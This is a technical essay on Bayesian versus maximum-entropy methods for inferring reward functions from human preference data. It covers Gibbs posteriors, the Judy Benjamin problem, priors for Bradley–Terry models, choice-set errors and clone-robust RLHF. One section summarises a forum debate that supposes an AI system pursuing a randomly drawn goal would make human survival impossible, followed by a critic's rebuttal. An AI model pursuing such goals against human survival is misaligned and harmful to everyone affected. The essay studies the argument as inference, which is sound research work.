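In *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, Zellner (1988) derived the result by comparing the information going into an inference with the information coming out. Bayes' rule makes the two equal, so it neither loses nor adds information. In the published discussion, Solomon Kullback pointed out that the proof needs only the single step above. José Bernardo doubted the premise because he did not see what a log-likelihood was supposed to be information about. Zellner replied that it measures the spread of the likelihood, and added that weighting the prior and the likelihood differently would lead to a rule other than Bayes'.

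Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, derive Bayes' rule from a constraint instead of a penalty. They apply relative entropy to the joint distribution of the unknown quantity and the data, with the choice model already included in the reference distribution. Here the joint distribution has six cells, one for each combination of a gap and an answer. The three cells in which the person picks A start with probabilities of 0.090, 0.167 and 0.244, which add up to 0.5. Once the person picks A, these cells must add up to 1. Minimising relative entropy under this constraint doubles each probability, which again gives 0.18, 0.33 and 0.49. Bayes' rule is therefore a special case of minimum relative entropy, provided the analyst includes the answer among the uncertain quantities and constrains the answer, not the reward.

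### Gibbs posteriors

Multiplying the second term of the minimisation by a weight w changes the solution to

p(r) ∝ m(r) exp(−w ℓ(r)).

Statisticians call this a *Gibbs posterior*. It equals the Bayesian posterior when w = 1 and the loss is the log-likelihood loss. It equals the reference distribution when w = 0, and it concentrates on the reward functions that fit best as w grows. The reward model of Qiao and colleagues uses w = 20, which raises each likelihood to the twentieth power.

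The loss ℓ does not have to come from a probability model. In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) argue that any loss connecting the data with the quantity of interest supports a valid update. They treat the choice of a belief distribution as a decision that minimizes the expected loss on the data plus some divergence from the prior. They then require that updating on two observations in sequence give the same result as updating on both together. Among a broad class of divergences, only relative entropy meets this requirement. The resulting update meets it because exp(−ℓ₁) exp(−ℓ₂) = exp(−(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)).

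Such a distribution can also have guarantees about its average loss on new data. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that these guarantees do not require a likelihood. But Bissiri and colleagues point out that minimising a bound on future error is not in itself a reason to believe the resulting distribution. They base their own argument on the requirement of coherence.

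The weight w is a new constant to set, separate from the rationality coefficient β. Setting w = 2 counts each answer twice, while setting β = 2 assumes a more careful person. After one answer for A, the probability of g = +1 is 0.62 with w = 2 and 0.59 with β = 2. When the loss is a true log-likelihood, the weight is 1. For other losses, Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to choose it, such as matching the spread of the posterior to a conventional confidence interval. Another method equates the expected loss on the data with the expected loss relative to the prior's peak. A uniform prior has no peak, so this method would set w to zero, and they advise against using it with such a prior.

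### One answer and ten answers

Suppose the person now compares A with B ten times and picks A every time. The table shows the probability that A is better. The last column uses a slack penalty of 0.1 per answer for each unit by which the average gap falls short of 0.5.

| Answers for A | Bradley–Terry, β = 1 | Expected margin of 0.5 | Same margin with slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
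| 5 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The expected-margin column stays at 0.62 because imposing the same constraint ten times has the same effect as imposing it once. Bayes' rule instead multiplies in a likelihood factor for each observation, so repeated observations count as additional evidence.

Both methods multiply the reference distribution by an exponential, but they set the multiplier in the exponent differently. Bayes' rule fixes it at 1 for each answer's log-likelihood, so the average gap changes with the number of answers, from 0.31 after one to 0.98 after ten. The constraint fixes the average gap at 0.5, which gives a multiplier of 0.834 however many answers there were. An analyst could raise the required average gap as answers accumulate, but would need something like a likelihood to know by how much.

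With slack, the number of answers affects the result until the distribution meets the margin. Each answer can add at most 0.1 to the total multiplier, so eight answers bring it to 0.8. The ninth raises it to 0.834, where the average gap reaches the margin of 0.5, and later answers have no effect. If the margin were 1, the largest possible gap, the average could never reach it, and every answer would multiply the probabilities by exp(0.1g). The result would be exactly a Gibbs posterior with a loss of 0.1(1 − g) per answer.

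With other margins the two differ because a Gibbs posterior penalises the average loss, whereas the slack penalty applies to the shortfall of the average gap. If the loss is zero for every gap above the margin, a very large gap under one reward function can't offset a negative gap under another in a Gibbs posterior, because the loss is never below zero.

### An observed average is not a known expectation

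The most common objection to maximum entropy as a way of learning concerns the expected values it takes as input. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, argues that no finite amount of evidence can imply that an expected value equals a definite number. A sample average only makes some expected values more plausible than others. Shalizi similarly objects to equating a sample average with an expected value, as described earlier.

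The step is nearly exact in one setting. Suppose each person in a group has a gap of −1, 0 or +1, independently and with equal probability, and a survey establishes that the group's average gap is exactly 0.5. In a group of four, the gaps must add up to 2, which can happen in ten ways. Counting these shows that a member picked at random has a gap of −1, 0 or +1 with probability 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 respectively. With eight people the probabilities are 0.11, 0.29 and 0.61, and as the group grows they approach the maximum-entropy values of 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62. This convergence is a general theorem, which *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning* (2011) describes as a hint that the two methods have a common origin. In *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, Shalizi concludes from the same mathematics that maximum entropy is only a shortcut for a probability calculation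 in special circumstances, not a principle of inference.

The theorem applies only to members of the surveyed group. If gaps are independent, somebody outside the group still has a probability of one third for each gap, whatever the survey found. Extending the result to that person requires a prior over populations that encodes a belief that people resemble each other.

Giffin and Caticha accept that one can always treat an expected value as the average of many imagined trials, which would make entropy unnecessary. They object that the trials are imaginary, and consider it safer to use the expected value directly. This reply is fair when someone has supplied an expected value. It is weaker for a preference between A and B, because the person says only which answer is better and the analyst invents the margin of 0.5.

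### Constraints in turn or together

Imposing two constraints one after the other can give a different answer from imposing both at once. Critics consider this a defect, but Giffin and Caticha argue that it is a feature because the two procedures suit different states of information.

They illustrate this with a factory that makes loaded dice, no two quite alike, on which face 2 comes up on average twice as often as face 5. A customer buys one die and tosses it. The factory average is a reasonable starting point, but tosses of this particular die should be able to override it. The customer therefore imposes the average first, uses the result as a prior and then applies Bayes' rule. A quality-control engineer instead tosses randomly chosen dice to learn about the whole factory. The average still holds for the factory, so the engineer's final distribution has to satisfy it as well as the data.

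In the reward example, let the constraint be an average gap of 0.5 and the data be answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. The table shows the probability that A is better.

| Answers | Average first, then Bayes' rule | Average and answers together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| One for A | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Ten for A | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Ten for B | 0.0002 | 0.53 |

The last column looks absurd if the answers come from one person whose rewards the analyst wants to learn. Ten answers for A have the same effect as ten for B, and either set lowers the probability that A is better. This happens because the two likelihoods differ by a factor of exp(10g), and the multiplier for the average gap cancels factors of this form. Holding the average gap fixed therefore removes all the information in the answers about which option is better. The answers still raise the probability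 of a tie from 0.27 to 0.44, because ten identical answers are improbable when the gap has the opposite sign.

Giffin and Caticha's distinction implies that an average over many people belongs in the prior for any one of them, and that the person's own answers should then override it. But the method doesn't determine which procedure applies. The analyst has to decide whether an old constraint still holds. This decision doesn't arise when all the information is data, because Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever order the data are processed in.

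### Changes of mind known in advance

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published a more fundamental objection in 1971. A Bayesian's current probability for any hypothesis must equal the probability they expect, on average, to have after learning something new, so if every possible finding would lower that probability, it is already too high.

Suppose an analyst gives each gap a probability of one third and expects to learn the average gap. Whatever the average is, maximum entropy will give a tie the probability 1 / (1 + exp(λ) + exp(−λ)), which is one third if λ = 0 and lower otherwise. Learning the average can therefore lower the probability of a tie but never raise it, so the analyst's current probability of one third is consistent only if the analyst is already certain that the average will be zero. Friedman and Shimony wrote about the energy of a physical system, where the analyst would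 have to be certain that the system's surroundings are infinitely hot.

Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, replied that "the expected value is the midpoint" and "I have no reason to favour any value" produce the same distribution because they mean the same thing. Friedman answered that the first is positive information and the second is a lack of it, and that they are equivalent only for someone who has already accepted Jaynes's rule. D. Gage and D. Hestenes defended the certainty about the expected value, since a uniform distribution has its mean at the midpoint. According to Friedman, though, this mean is only a provisional estimate, and being certain that it will survive all evidence would make it impossible to learn any other value.

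He also considered constraints that place the average between two limits. If the midpoint lies outside those limits, the maximum-entropy distribution puts the average at the limit nearer to it, so the conflict remains. In *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (1973), Shimony rejected another defence, by Hobson.

Another way to avoid the conflict is to deny that a constraint is an event with a probability. An analyst who never expected to be told an average has no earlier probabilities with which the new ones could conflict. This reply fails for preference feedback, because anyone who asks whether A or B is better knows that the answer will be one or the other. With an expected margin of 0.5 for the winner, the probability of a tie falls from 0.33 to 0.27 after either answer. If the analyst bet at these probabilities, someone could charge the analyst 33 cents for a bet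 that pays one dollar on a tie, then buy it back for 27 cents after the answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a tie stays at 0.33 after either answer.

In *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, Ortega (2026) identifies the general condition that the expected-margin update does not meet. Any update that balances a reward against relative entropy has an exponential form that looks like Bayes' rule, but it is a Bayesian posterior only if a single joint distribution over hypotheses and signals produces all the updates. The exponent must then equal the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, apart from a constant that is the same for all hypotheses and doesn't affect the result.

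Under the Bradley–Terry model, the ratio is also the same in both directions. An answer for A multiplies the probability of g = +1 by 1.46, from 0.33 to 0.49, and learning that g = +1 would multiply the probability of an answer for A by the same factor, from 0.50 to 0.73. No joint distribution can produce the expected-margin updates, because both answers lower the probability of a tie.

In 1986, Teddy Seidenfeld extended Friedman and Shimony's objection to relative entropy and to constraints on the odds between two events. Citing Seidenfeld's work, Shalizi says that a group at Albany, where Giffin and Caticha worked, is wrong to claim that maximum entropy is always compatible with Bayesian updating. Giffin and Caticha's derivation of Bayes' rule is sound, but it covers only observed data. The objections concern expected values and odds, and the derivation doesn't show that maximum entropy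 agrees with conditioning in those cases.

Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, accepts that the two methods conflict and argues that this counts against conditioning. That position is consistent but hard to adopt for preference feedback. An analyst with a believable choice model would have to give up conditioning, which counts evidence, for maximum entropy, whose updates are partly predictable.

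### The Judy Benjamin problem

*A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) describes a soldier, Judy Benjamin, who is lost in a region with four equal areas. Blue and Red territory each contain a headquarters area and a second-company area, and Judy gives each area a probability of one quarter. Headquarters then radios that *if* she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters area. The message seems to contain nothing about whether she is in Red or Blue, but minimising relative entropy raises the probability of Blue from 0.50 to 0.53. Van Fraassen presented this as a difficulty for the method.

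Moving from even odds to 3 to 1 inside Red adds 0.131 units of relative entropy for each unit of probability on Red. Minimizing relative entropy therefore shifts probability to Blue, and the odds of Red against Blue become exp(−0.131), or 0.88. *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020) observes that information about a conditional probability almost always makes the condition less probable than under the uniform distribution.

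The same thing happens with rewards. Suppose an adviser tells the analyst, "If A and B differ at all, the odds are nine to one that A is better." If the analyst initially gave each gap a probability of one third, minimum relative entropy raises the probability of a tie to 0.42. It would do the same if the odds favoured B. The analyst therefore knows before the adviser speaks that a tie will become more probable unless the odds are even, which is the conflict Seidenfeld described.

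Defenders of minimum relative entropy can point to the limiting case. If headquarters said that Judy was certainly not in Red's second-company area, ordinary conditioning would rule out that area and give Blue a probability of two thirds. Minimum relative entropy gives the same result, and smaller values as the odds become less extreme. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* argues that the critics misapply assumptions of independence. *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011) instead uses Jeffrey's rule to keep Blue at one half, and finds a different distance measure that gives the same answer. Measuring relative entropy in the opposite direction, from the old distribution to the new one, also leaves Blue at one half.

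The most useful response for an analyst is to model how the message came to be sent. Grove (2013), in *Probability Update*, maintains that ordinary conditioning handles the case and agrees with intuition. *Updating Probabilities* explains that this requires a larger space of possibilities, in which each part of Blue keeps its probability of one quarter. Judy's belief should depend on when headquarters would have sent this message, which a constraint on the conditional probability leaves out. If headquarters would have reported the odds within Red wherever she was, the report is no evidence about whether she is in Blue. If it reports such odds more often when she is in Red, Blue becomes less probable.

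### Constraint or data

To decide how to enter a piece of feedback, the analyst can check whether a second, independent report with the same content should increase their confidence, and whether a different report could have arrived instead. A person's choice between A and B passes both checks, so it is data and needs a likelihood. The thirty judgements of A, B and C are data for the same reason.

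| Feedback | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Choices, rankings and demonstrations | Data, with a likelihood for each independent judgement |
| Win totals without the separate judgements | Data, with a likelihood for the totals |
| The average gap in a large surveyed group | An expected-value constraint on a random member, followed by Bayes' rule for that member's own answers |
| A relation that must hold, such as "more money is never worse" | A hard constraint, which is the same as conditioning |
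| A probability that the analyst adopts from a trusted expert | A probability constraint |
| A remark such as "A and B are about equally good" | A loss function with a stated weight, or a likelihood for the remark |

Remarks are the hardest to classify, because an analyst rarely knows how often people would make them under each reward function. Bissiri and colleagues discuss an expert who says that a quantity θ is close to zero, and propose the loss wθ². With w = 1, applying this loss to the gap between A and B changes the probabilities from one third each to 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. If a second expert independently says the same thing, the probability of a tie rises from 0.58 to 0.79, as it should with new evidence. Repeating a constraint on the average of g² would change nothing. If the second expert is only quoting the first, the analyst should count the remark once.

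## Choosing the reward space, the reference distribution and the choice set

Analysts who want to avoid extra assumptions usually choose a uniform reference distribution, but which distribution is uniform depends on how they describe the rewards. In the earlier example, a distribution that was uniform over reward gaps between −5 and 5 was not uniform over choice probabilities.

With β = 1, if r(A) − r(B) is uniform from −3 to 3, the two rewards differ by less than 1 with probability 0.33 and never by more than 3. If the person's chance of picking A is instead uniform from 0 to 1, the rewards differ by less than 1 with probability 0.46 and by more than 3 with probability 0.09.

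The range can matter more than the choice of variable. After the person has picked A once, A has a 0.67 chance of winning again if the prior is uniform over win probabilities, and a 0.70 chance if it is uniform over reward gaps from −3 to 3. The seemingly less committal range of −10 to 10 raises the chance to 0.90, because most gaps in that range are so large that a person almost never picks the worse option.

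### What the usual reward spaces take for granted

Analysts normally choose a family of reward functions and then a distribution over its parameters. In the linear family, the reward is a weighted sum of features. The robot that Mirenzi and Admoni analyse starts with a uniform distribution over weight vectors on the unit sphere. This gives everyone preferences of the same overall strength and leaves β to account for any differences. It also affects how many features a typical person cares about. The probability that one feature accounts for more than half of the squared length of the weight vector is 0.88 with three features and 0.15 with ten. An analyst who adds features as a precaution therefore makes people who care mostly about one feature less probable.

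Independent normal weights let the strength vary, but they depend on the units. A standard deviation of 1 per mile equals 0.62 per kilometre, so an analyst who converts the data to kilometres but keeps the standard deviation at 1 lets distance matter 1.6 times as much. A wide normal distribution isn't neutral either. If the gap between two options has a standard deviation of 10, the person has a 0.83 probability of choosing the same option more than nine times in ten, compared with 0.03 if the standard deviation is 1.

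An analyst who gives each state, such as each square of a map, its own reward doesn't have to choose features. If these rewards are independent, however, the analyst learns nothing about other puddles from watching a person walk around one. Similar routes still get similar rewards because they share squares. If each square's reward has variance 1, the difference in reward between two routes of 100 squares has a standard deviation of 4.5 when they share 90 squares and 14.1 when they share none. If whole *routes* had independent rewards instead, the standard deviation would be the same in both cases.

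When the reward model is a neural network, the reference distribution is implicit. The random starting weights and the training procedure make some reward functions easier to reach than others, and this bias determines which function is learned when several fit the feedback equally well. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats such a bias much like a prior. Suppose that, with probability 1 − δ, the true reward function is sparse (for instance, zero in most situations), and that the learner returns a sparse function whenever one fits. If a given mistake in the model of human behaviour is harmless for every sparse reward function, the learner finds a reward equivalent to the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer has to judge whether people's rewards are sparse.

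### Transformation groups

Jaynes wanted two people with the same information to assign the same probabilities, whichever variables they used. He proposed being indifferent between *problems* instead of between events. If a change turns a problem into an equivalent one, both problems must get the same distribution. For example, two observers whose watches run at different speeds face the same problem when they estimate the rate of some process. The only density for the rate that meets this requirement is proportional to 1/rate. An analyst who knows nothing about how strong a person's preferences are could use the same form for the scale of the rewards.

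The case closest to preference feedback is an unknown probability of success θ. Jaynes imagined a population whose members hold conflicting beliefs about θ and all receive the same new evidence. By Bayes' rule, the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor a:

θ′ = aθ / (1 − θ + aθ).

He defined complete ignorance as a distribution of beliefs that no such evidence changes. The logarithm of the odds simply shifts by ln a, so the distribution must look the same after any shift, which makes it flat in the log-odds. In terms of θ,

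f(θ) ∝ 1 / (θ(1 − θ)).

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal β times the reward gap, so Jaynes's argument supports a reference distribution that is uniform over the gap rather than over the win probability θ. After eight wins in ten comparisons, this choice gives an expected win probability of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the uniform distribution over θ.

Jaynes defends the result with the example of a chemist who sees one sample of an unknown compound dissolve in water and concludes that all of it will. The uniform distribution gives the next sample only a two-thirds chance of dissolving. But a person's choices are less regular than solubility, and someone who picked A today may pick B tomorrow. Jaynes shows that updating his ignorance distribution on one success and one failure gives exactly the uniform distribution over θ, which therefore suits someone who already knows that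 both outcomes are possible, as an analyst usually does when the choice is between two written answers.

The flat distribution over gaps has an infinite total, and if A wins ten times out of ten, the posterior still can't be normalised. Jaynes responded by treating such a distribution as the measure relative to which one maximises entropy, after adding whatever one knows about the plausible range. Symmetry also fully determines the distribution only if the transformations have as many parameters as the problem. If an analyst claims ignorance of a scale but not of a location, the density for the location remains arbitrary. The weights of a neural network have no obvious symmetries that would settle which reward functions are plausible.

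### Conditions on Bradley–Terry priors

In *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, Whelan (2017) starts from properties that a prior for rating sports teams should have. Swapping two teams, or swapping wins and losses, should not change the prior. Its total probability must be finite. The prior for any two teams should not depend on how many other teams are in the model.

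A maximum-entropy prior fails the last condition. Whelan measures entropy relative to a distribution that is uniform in every pair's win probability. For two options this gives the uniform distribution used above, with probability 0.46 of a gap below 1. For more options the density is a product over all pairs,

Π σ(gᵢⱼ) σ(−gᵢⱼ),

and each factor favours small gaps. Adding a third option raises the probability of a gap below 1 between A and B to 0.56, although nobody has compared anything. With a hundred options, each gap has a standard deviation of only about 0.2, so the analyst starts out almost certain that all the options are about equally good.

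Whelan also finds that two other priors fail: one that is flat in every reward has an infinite total, and a Dirichlet prior, which spreads probability over strengths exp(r) that add up to 1, treats wins and losses differently. Independent normal priors with equal variances meet all four conditions, and so do independent priors proportional to σ(r)^η σ(−r)^η. This second kind has the same effect as giving each option η imaginary wins and η imaginary losses against an opponent with reward zero. Phelan and Whelan (2017), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry for Applications in Major League Baseball*, note that when η = 1 it resembles a normal prior with a variance of about 3.3.

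In both families, the analyst has to choose one number, the width. For the thirty judgements of answers A, B and C, the width changes the most probable rewards as follows.

| Prior on each reward | Gap between neighbouring answers |
|---|---|
| Flat | 0.58 |
| One imaginary win and one imaginary loss | 0.53 |
| Normal, variance 1 | 0.50 |
| Normal, variance 0.1 | 0.23 |

The conditions suit a league table, where favouring a team in advance would be unfair. They are less compelling for an analyst learning about a person's preferences. Few people prefer a rude answer to a polite one, and an analyst who knows this has good reason not to treat the answers symmetrically.

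### Treating every possible goal as equally plausible

The choice of description is also central to a dispute on an online AI safety forum about how a trained system's goals will extend to situations outside its training. One participant starts from zero knowledge and treats the goal as a random draw from all possible goals. Very few possible states of the world are compatible with human life, so a system that pursued a randomly drawn goal very effectively would probably make human survival impossible. The participant calls maximum entropy a bad place to end but a good place to start, since one can then add information, for example that training makes the system's goal resemble the intended one. On this view, anyone who finds the conclusion absurd is relying on unstated assumptions.

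A critic replies that the argument proves too much, because the same reasoning implies that most possible goals are best satisfied by a universe of featureless hydrogen and radiation. It would also have led somebody who had never met humans to predict, very confidently, that humans don't want to survive. The critic argues that the world is far more regular than this. A sled's speed depends mainly on friction and gravity, not on every detail of the landscape, and the way values generalise probably depends on a few factors too. Neural networks could not generalise at all without a bias towards some hypotheses over others. Requiring the goal to match the behaviour seen in training doesn't solve the problem, because behaviour everywhere else would still look random. The first participant eventually said that the two largely agreed and were talking past each other.

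A small calculation supports the critic's last point. Suppose a person or system faces ten situations and picks A or B in each. If all 1,024 patterns of choices are equally probable, the tenth choice is still A with probability one half after nine choices of A. If instead each choice is A with the same unknown probability, and that probability is uniform from 0 to 1, the tenth is A with probability 10/11. Both distributions have maximum entropy, the first over complete patterns and the second over the shared probability. If we start from complete patterns, all generalisation must therefore come from added information that links one situation to another. But the first participant is right that people should state such links openly, and the critic's objection does not apply to maximum entropy over a few shared factors.

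### Options the person never considered

The choice set raises similar problems, because the analyst usually has to guess it. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging. Suppose the robot considers two reward functions equally probable, one that assigns the flashy packet 2 more units of reward than the cheaper one, and one that assigns it 2 fewer. With β = 1, the purchase raises the probability of the first to 0.88. If the robot knew the shopper had seen only the flashy packet, the probability would stay at 0.5.

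The paper tests errors in the robot's assumed choice set using simulated grids, where a human demonstrates a route past lava to a goal. The robot starts with a uniform prior over two of the three reward weights. Regret is the reward the robot loses compared with a robot that knows the true choice set. Average regret was about zero when the human's and robot's sets only partly overlapped but both contained the best route. It was 0.23 when only the robot's set contained the best route and that set included all the human's options. It was 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7, when only the robot's set contained the best route and the human had options the robot didn't know about.

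In the worst cases, the human chose the less bad of two poor routes, but that route was the worst in the robot's assumed choice set, so the robot inferred that the human preferred long routes through lava. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large assumed choice set. A set that includes all the human's real alternatives also includes something worse than what the human chose, so the robot can't completely reverse the human's preferences.

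### Near-duplicates and Luce's axiom

A large choice set is likely to contain many options that hardly differ. Suppose there are ten equally good routes to a goal, one going left around an obstacle and nine nearly identical ones going right. With equal rewards, the Boltzmann rule predicts that the person goes left one time in ten. If the person goes left half the time, an analyst with β = 1 infers that the left route's reward is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. If the analyst had drawn the map more finely and listed 99 routes on the right, the same behaviour would imply a difference of ln 99, or about 4.6.

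This happens because the Boltzmann rule satisfies Luce's axiom of choice. As Hamilton and colleagues state it, if S is a subset of a larger choice set T, then

P_S(i) = P_T(i) / Σ P_T(k), where the sum runs over the options k in S.

Under Luce's choice axiom, removing options never changes the ratio between the probabilities of those that remain. The axiom holds exactly when each option has a fixed positive strength and people choose in proportion to strength. Setting the strengths to exp(β r) gives the Boltzmann rule. People often choose in stages, first a category and then an option within it, such as a side of the obstacle and then a route. Luce knew this and expected the categories to affect the result of complex choices, but he defended the axiom for simple ones.

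In the standard objection to the axiom, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The axiom keeps the car and the red bus equally probable, so the probability of driving falls from one half to one third, the same as for each bus. It would be more plausible for the car to keep its half and for the buses to share the rest.

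Deriving the Boltzmann rule from maximum entropy doesn't avoid the objection. Shannon's entropy is relative to a uniform distribution over the listed options, so the choice of options determines the reference distribution. An analyst could instead use a reference that gives one half to the left route and one eighteenth to each route on the right. With equal rewards, the rule would then predict going left half the time.

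### Correcting for similarity

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a general correction of this kind. LESS stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It divides each option's exponentiated reward by the total similarity between that option and all options, including itself:

P(i) ∝ exp(r(i)) / Σ s(i, j).

The similarity s(i, j) is a bell-shaped function of the distance between the options' features. With maximum similarity set to 1, the left route has a total similarity of 1 and each of the nine identical routes on the right has a total of 9, so the model predicts going left half the time and infers no preference from it. If no options resemble each other, the model reduces to the Boltzmann rule.

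Between these extremes, the answer depends on the width of the bell curve, called the bandwidth. If each pair of routes on the right has a similarity of 0.5, each of those routes has a total of 5, and a person who goes left half the time appears to prefer left by 0.59. Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth that best describes how densely a sample of routes fills the feature space. As printed, their formula includes each route's similarity to itself, a term that grows without limit as the bandwidth shrinks. The best bandwidth would then always be zero, so an analyst using the formula should leave that term out.

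An online experiment tested LESS with 80 people, three of whom failed an attention check. Some participants chose between equally long routes to the left and right of an obstacle, and 47.5 per cent went left. Others saw two additional routes on the right. The Boltzmann rule predicts that the share going left would drop to 23 per cent, and LESS predicts that it would stay at 47.5 per cent. The actual share was 41 per cent, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. Only 37 people saw the additional routes, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, and the additional routes may still have had a small effect. An analyst using the Boltzmann rule would infer a preference of 0.10 for the right from the first group and 0.73 for the left from the second.

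The evidence that LESS improves *inference* is more mixed. In simulations, each model recovered the reward better when the demonstrations came from that same model, so the advantage depends on how people choose. The Boltzmann rule learns too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives and too much from one with few. In a further test, twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and one task was to keep it away from a laptop. The researchers repeated the inference with different random samples of alternative trajectories. With one demonstration and at most 100 alternatives, LESS gave more consistent results on the laptop task. When they pooled all twelve demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so consistency doesn't establish accuracy.

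### Near-duplicates in preference data

Language-model developers usually collect choices between two answers, which reduces the problem, but it returns with longer lists. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on choices among four answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize: one concise answer from GPT-3.5 and three more informative ones from GPT-4. Even when a large majority of the annotators preferred GPT-4's style, the reward model gave GPT-3.5's answers higher scores. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer the informative style and pick among those three answers at random, each of the three gets 23 per cent of the choices and the concise answer gets 30 per cent. The Boltzmann rule then gives the concise answer a reward 0.25 higher than each of the others.

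Near-duplicates can also distort pairwise data if no single reward function fits the record. Suppose the record of thirty judgements also contained three copies of C, each with C's results against A and B, and that C and its copies split their comparisons with one another evenly. A would then have 32 wins and B would have 34. Since both faced the same opponents equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit would give B a reward about 0.15 higher than A's, even though A beat B eight times in ten.

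Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard method of fitting rewards has this weakness. This method maximises the likelihood minus a penalty on squared rewards, which amounts to an independent normal prior on each answer's reward. The prior meets all of Whelan's conditions, but it treats a near-copy as an unrelated answer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which a model trained on synthetic comparisons of two options almost always chose the one the simulated majority preferred. After the researchers added a third option, the model almost always chose the other of the original two.

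As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to answers that resemble others. In the example, giving C and each of its copies a quarter of the weight restores the original rewards of 0.58, 0 and −0.58. They prove that near-duplicates have little effect on their weighted method, and in a test with language models as annotators, duplicates changed its rewards much less than they changed the standard fit's. The method needs a measure of distance between answers, and they suggest comparing numerical representations of the text. Two answers that differ only in the word "not" may be close by that measure, although a person would judge them very differently.

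## Setting the rationality coefficient and testing the choice model

After choosing the rewards, the reference distribution and the choice set, an analyst still needs to set β. Many methods set it to 1 without comment. This often doesn't change the ranking of the options, but β also controls how much each answer changes the reward distribution. If people's choices are far from the Boltzmann rule, no value of β will help much, so the rule also needs testing.

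### Why comparisons do not determine β

One kind of feedback from one person reveals only the product of β and the reward gap. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) explicitly follows the usual convention of assuming that the noise in the gap has a scale of 1.

A prior on the rewards can make β look well determined even though the choices do not identify it. Suppose a person picks A over B 90 per cent of the time in a very long record, so that β times the reward gap between A and B is 2.20. The analyst gives each reward an independent normal prior with variance 1 and considers β = 1 and β = 4 equally likely. The posterior probabilities of these two values are then 0.56 and 0.44, and more comparisons of A and B will not change them. With hundreds of options, β would look well determined, but the estimate would only be the spread of the fitted products of β and reward,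 divided by the standard deviation that the analyst had assumed for the rewards.

The analyst needs choices between options of known reward to separate the rationality coefficient β from the rewards. Several sets of choices that share the same rewards also help, but they give only the ratios between the sets' β values.

### Calibration with known rewards

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, describe a calibration procedure. The analyst gives the person a reward function to pursue, records the choices c, and picks the β that maximises

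Σ [β r(c) − ln Σ exp(β r(c′))],

where the outer sum runs over the calibration choices and the inner one over each choice set. The derivative is zero when the Boltzmann rule earns the same average reward as the person did. Calibration therefore measures the expected shortfall ε on tasks with known rewards and converts it into β.

For example, suppose a person plays a game in which one option always pays £1 more than the other, and picks the better option 18 times out of 20. Then β = ln 9, or 2.20 per pound. If the same person picks answer A over answer B 75 per cent of the time, the reward gap is ln 3 / 2.20, which is worth 50 pence. With only 20 choices, however, an approximate 95 per cent interval for β runs from 0.7 to 3.7, so the gap could be worth between 30 pence and £1.49 even if the 75 per cent were exact.

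The conversion assumes that people judge answers as carefully as they play for money. An alternative is to include money in the comparison. If a person picks A over B 75 per cent of the time, but only 25 per cent of the time when B comes with £1, the pound has lowered the log-odds of picking A by 2.20, so β is 2.20 per pound. This method assumes instead that money simply adds to the reward of an answer.

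Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration on small simulated maps, where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. They estimated β from four known reward functions with five pieces of feedback each, then used five more pieces to infer an unknown reward function from a list of 1,000. They measured regret, which is the true reward lost by acting on the average inferred reward function. When the simulated person made many mistakes, the fitted β led to much lower regret than β = 1, and about the same regret as the true β.

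### The cost of a wrong β

They also found that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, and a simple case shows why. Suppose that either A is better than B by 1 or B is better than A by 1, with equal prior probability, and that the person's true β is 0.5. The person then picks the worse option 38 per cent of the time. A natural measure of error is −ln of the probability that the analyst gives to the truth after one answer:

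| β that the analyst assumes | Average error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the answer) | 0.693 |
| 0.05 | 0.687 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.663 |
| 5 | 1.894 |

If the rationality coefficient β is set too low, the analyst wastes information but still does better on average than by ignoring the answer. A single mistaken answer can almost rule out the true reward function when β is too high. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, and they recommend erring on the low side.

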